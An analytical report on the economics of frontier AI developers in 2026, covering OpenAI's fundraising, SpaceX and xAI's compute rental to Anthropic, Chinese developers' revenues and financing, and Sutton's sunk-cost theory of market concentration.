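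OpenAI's difficulty in raising $20 billion is therefore important. In September, it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had secured about $11 billion by early November and gave investors more time, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). The missing $9 billion would cover less than three months of the planned shortfall in 2027, so OpenAI can manage without it for now. The gap would matter more if the same investors also stayed away from the listing planned for the first half of 2027. Borrowing is also expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies.

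Two flat months are weak evidence about 2027, because a successful model could restore growth as quickly as GPT-6 did. But OpenAI has to keep paying for compute between successful models, and its plan includes few years in which it can afford an unsuccessful one.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX absorbed xAI, which trains the Grok models, in February 2026. In 2025, the AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of about twice that and capital spending of $12.7 billion, according to Tunguz, an investor who analysed SpaceX's share prospectus. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* put the AI segment's free cash flow at negative $14 billion.

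Renting chips to competitors has changed those accounts. SpaceX's AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion in total revenue, or about $5.0 billion, which equals two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. Anthropic's total spending on short-term compute that quarter was also about $5.0 billion, so SpaceX may have supplied nearly all of that compute.

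SpaceX's AI unit lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, but it probably made a profit in the third. SpaceX's operating profit that quarter was $2.79 billion, of which Starlink and related services earned $2.37 billion. If the rocket business lost about $0.5 billion, as it did in the second quarter, AI earned roughly $1 billion.

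That profit is small compared with SpaceX's capital spending, which was $18.37 billion in the second quarter, including $15.83 billion for AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Capital spending rose to $19.6 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, according to The Primer Desk. If operating profit were its only incoming cash, then at third-quarter rates it would cover 14% of capital spending, and the reserves would last about 18 months. Both actual figures are higher because depreciation reduces profit without using cash.

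Analysts expect SpaceX's yearly capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Lenders already seem less keen to lend to the company. Tunguz found that all the bonds SpaceX sold in June were trading below face value, with the longest-dated at about 91 cents on the dollar, though rising interest rates also reduce the price of long bonds.

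Without Anthropic's rent, SpaceX would have had an operating loss of about $2.2 billion in the third quarter, because most of the costs of the idle chips would have continued. SpaceX's largest tenants can leave within months, but its bonds run for up to 30 years.

Morningstar argued that if Grok gave SpaceX a lasting advantage, Anthropic would be the last company SpaceX would rent xAI's servers to. This is a fair reason to doubt Grok's commercial strength, but not proof that xAI has given up. Tunguz reported that Grok 4.5 ranked fourth on a leading index, within six points of the best model. If the rented chips would otherwise have stood idle, as Morningstar suggests, the rent supports xAI's training without slowing it. The more capacity SpaceX rents out, the less likely it is that all of it would have been idle.

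### Chinese developers

Chinese developers earn far less from their models than OpenAI or Anthropic. These figures for mid-2026 come mainly from the research firm Rhodium, by way of 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026):

| Developer | Annualised revenue, $ billion | Valuation ÷ revenue | Gross margin |
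|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (AI models only) | 2.4 | – | – |
| Z.ai | 1.6–1.8 | 46 | 26% |
| Moonshot | 1.0 | 50 | – |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | – | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 0.5–1.0 | 163 | 45% |

Epoch AI's higher figure for DeepSeek's revenue would lower the company's valuation multiple to about 74 times revenue. Rhodium estimates that the multiple was 34 at OpenAI and 21 at Anthropic.

Z.ai's revenue grew more than 20-fold between January and August, but from a base of only $74 million. In 2025, neither Z.ai nor MiniMax earned enough to pay its non-compute costs, so coverage was negative at both, compared with about 24% at Anthropic.

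Investors have so far made up the difference. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together raised 179 billion yuan, or about $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. High valuations let the founders raise large sums while giving up little ownership. At DeepSeek's reported valuation of $74 billion, selling 5% of the company would raise $3.7 billion, several times its yearly revenue. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai. But $27 billion would cover only about eight months of Anthropic's compute bill at the third-quarter rate. A weak stock market would also cut off the main source of money for all four companies.

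Alibaba has larger businesses to draw on, but they are under pressure too. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* found that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Slow consumer spending in China limits how much more these companies can earn from shopping and advertising. The state provides about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, but Rhodium Group expects any larger state effort to focus on chips rather than frontier laboratories.

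US export controls also limit the supply of advanced chips, so a Chinese developer can have money that it can't spend on training. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 partly because it had trouble getting AI chips. For such a company, a long runway may just mean that it couldn't spend its cash. Supplies improved in 2026, as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made more chips and Nvidia began shipping its H200 to China in August. A new dispute between the US and Chinese governments could reverse that. Job advertisements Epoch AI collected from six Chinese companies show that many still rely on Nvidia while they try domestic alternatives.

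Rhodium Group expects China's AI capital spending to double to $139 billion in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. Even if chips became freely available, the funding gap would still be large.

Developers that release open weights also have to compete with companies that paid nothing to train the model, because anyone can run it and sell access. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* summarises an Epoch AI report that tracked Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Twelve competitors were offering the model within a day of its release in August, and 26 by mid-September. Z.ai's share of the model's usage on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

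Moonshot has tried to recover some of this money. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to reach a separate agreement before selling access to the model. Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of the related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. 张 notes that the law is unsettled on whether anyone can own copyright in model weights, so the licence may be hard to enforce.

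### Why rising costs can leave fewer firms

The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explained why some industries stay concentrated however large they grow. A sunk cost is one that a company can't recover if it leaves the market. In a standard model with N identical competitors, each earns S ÷ N² before fixed costs, where S is total customer spending. If each has to pay a fixed cost F to compete, the market can support at most

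N = √(S ÷ F)

| Illustration, $ billion | Customer spending | Fixed cost per firm | Firms supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| Spending quadruples, fixed cost unchanged | 400 | 4 | 10 |
| Both quadruple | 400 | 16 | 5 |
| Spending quadruples, fixed cost rises ninefold | 400 | 36 | 3 |

If F is the price of a basic factory, a growing market attracts more firms. Sutton was mainly interested in industries where companies choose F themselves, for example by spending on advertising or research to win customers. In those industries, a bigger market makes it worthwhile to spend more, so F rises with S and the number of firms need not grow. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries and found that those with heavy advertising remained concentrated even in the largest markets.

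Research compute fits this description well. Developers decide how much to buy, they can't recover what they spend on failed experiments, and customers readily move to a better model. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra applied similar reasoning to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). They found fierce competition among leading developers, but argued that high fixed costs and economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later. They also warned about companies that control several stages of the business, such as a cloud company that develops its own models and also sells compute to rival developers.

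So far, the 2026 figures suggest that revenue is growing faster than compute spending. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $17.6 billion in 2025. It will be nearly five times that in 2026 if Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third and OpenAI reaches $35 billion. Their combined compute spending will rise about 3.4-fold, or 4.3-fold if OpenAI's overrun went entirely on compute. By Sutton's formula, the market could support slightly more firms than a year earlier. This test is crude because compute spending includes inference and the two companies are far from identical. The danger is that revenue growth will slow while developers keep increasing their research budgets.

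### Why more firms could survive

Developers can compete for less money by following the leaders. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July cast doubt on the idea that US companies could keep their lead by outspending Chinese rivals, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in the sell-off that followed. Dario Amodei and others had expected Chinese developers to need at least another six months.

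Following the leading developers increases the number of good models more than the number of firms that can pay for new research. A follower depends on another firm to make each advance first, and its low prices reduce what that firm can earn. Z.ai, itself a follower, lost earnings in the same way when hosting companies took most of its customers. A market could therefore have dozens of good models but only two or three companies able to fund the next advance.

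Smaller developers have a better chance of making a profit with specialised models. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton argued that heavy research spending leads to less concentration in industries made up of separate submarkets, because success in one submarket brings few customers in the others. A developer of video or medical models can survive without matching a frontier research budget, as long as general models don't become good enough to take its customers. Separate submarkets offer less protection in AI than in most industries, because one general model can already write software, answer medical questions and analyse images.

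Suppliers also have reasons to keep several developers in business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have less bargaining power if a single developer bought most of their capacity, and chip companies want more than one large customer. Chinese suppliers also back several developers. WireScreen (2026) found that Tencent had invested in all five of China's leading AI start-ups and Alibaba in three, although both companies train competing models. OpenAI accounts for about 45% of Oracle's contracted revenue, so Oracle would have good reason to offer easier terms if OpenAI ran short of cash. But most of the big suppliers now spend more than their operations bring in, so they can't support weak customers indefinitely.

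### Exits, mergers and narrower aims

Several developers have already changed course:

| Developer | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | Stopped training very large models in early 2025 and built business products on DeepSeek's | Only the largest companies could afford to keep training such models |
| Baichuan | Narrowed its work to medicine in April 2025 | It had spread itself over too many businesses |
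| Apple | Chose Google's Gemini in January 2026 as the basis for its own models | Google had the most capable technology |
| xAI | Merged into SpaceX in February 2026 | Rockets and satellites could help put AI computing in space |

01.AI is the clearest case of cost forcing a developer out of frontier training. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, moved much of the training team to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Apple's case is better evidence that money alone doesn't produce a competitive model, because Apple had plenty of it.

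xAI's case is mixed. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) said that reusable rockets and large-scale satellite manufacturing could make computing in orbit cheap and quick to deploy. The merger also gave a business with $14 billion of negative free cash flow access to Starlink's profits and, four months later, to the stock market. SpaceX didn't have to give rescue as a reason for the merger to have that effect.

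Mistral has stayed independent on a much smaller budget. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round led by the chip-equipment maker ASML. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in less than three weeks. Mistral sells models that European companies and governments can run on their own systems, a business that depends less on having the best model.

None of the five laboratories with the most compute at the end of 2025 has stopped training frontier models. The companies that left or narrowed their aims were much smaller or, like Apple, had never been at the frontier. Amazon has expanded its model development, releasing its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026. It can pay for this work from retail and cloud sales, which is much easier than raising the money from investors.
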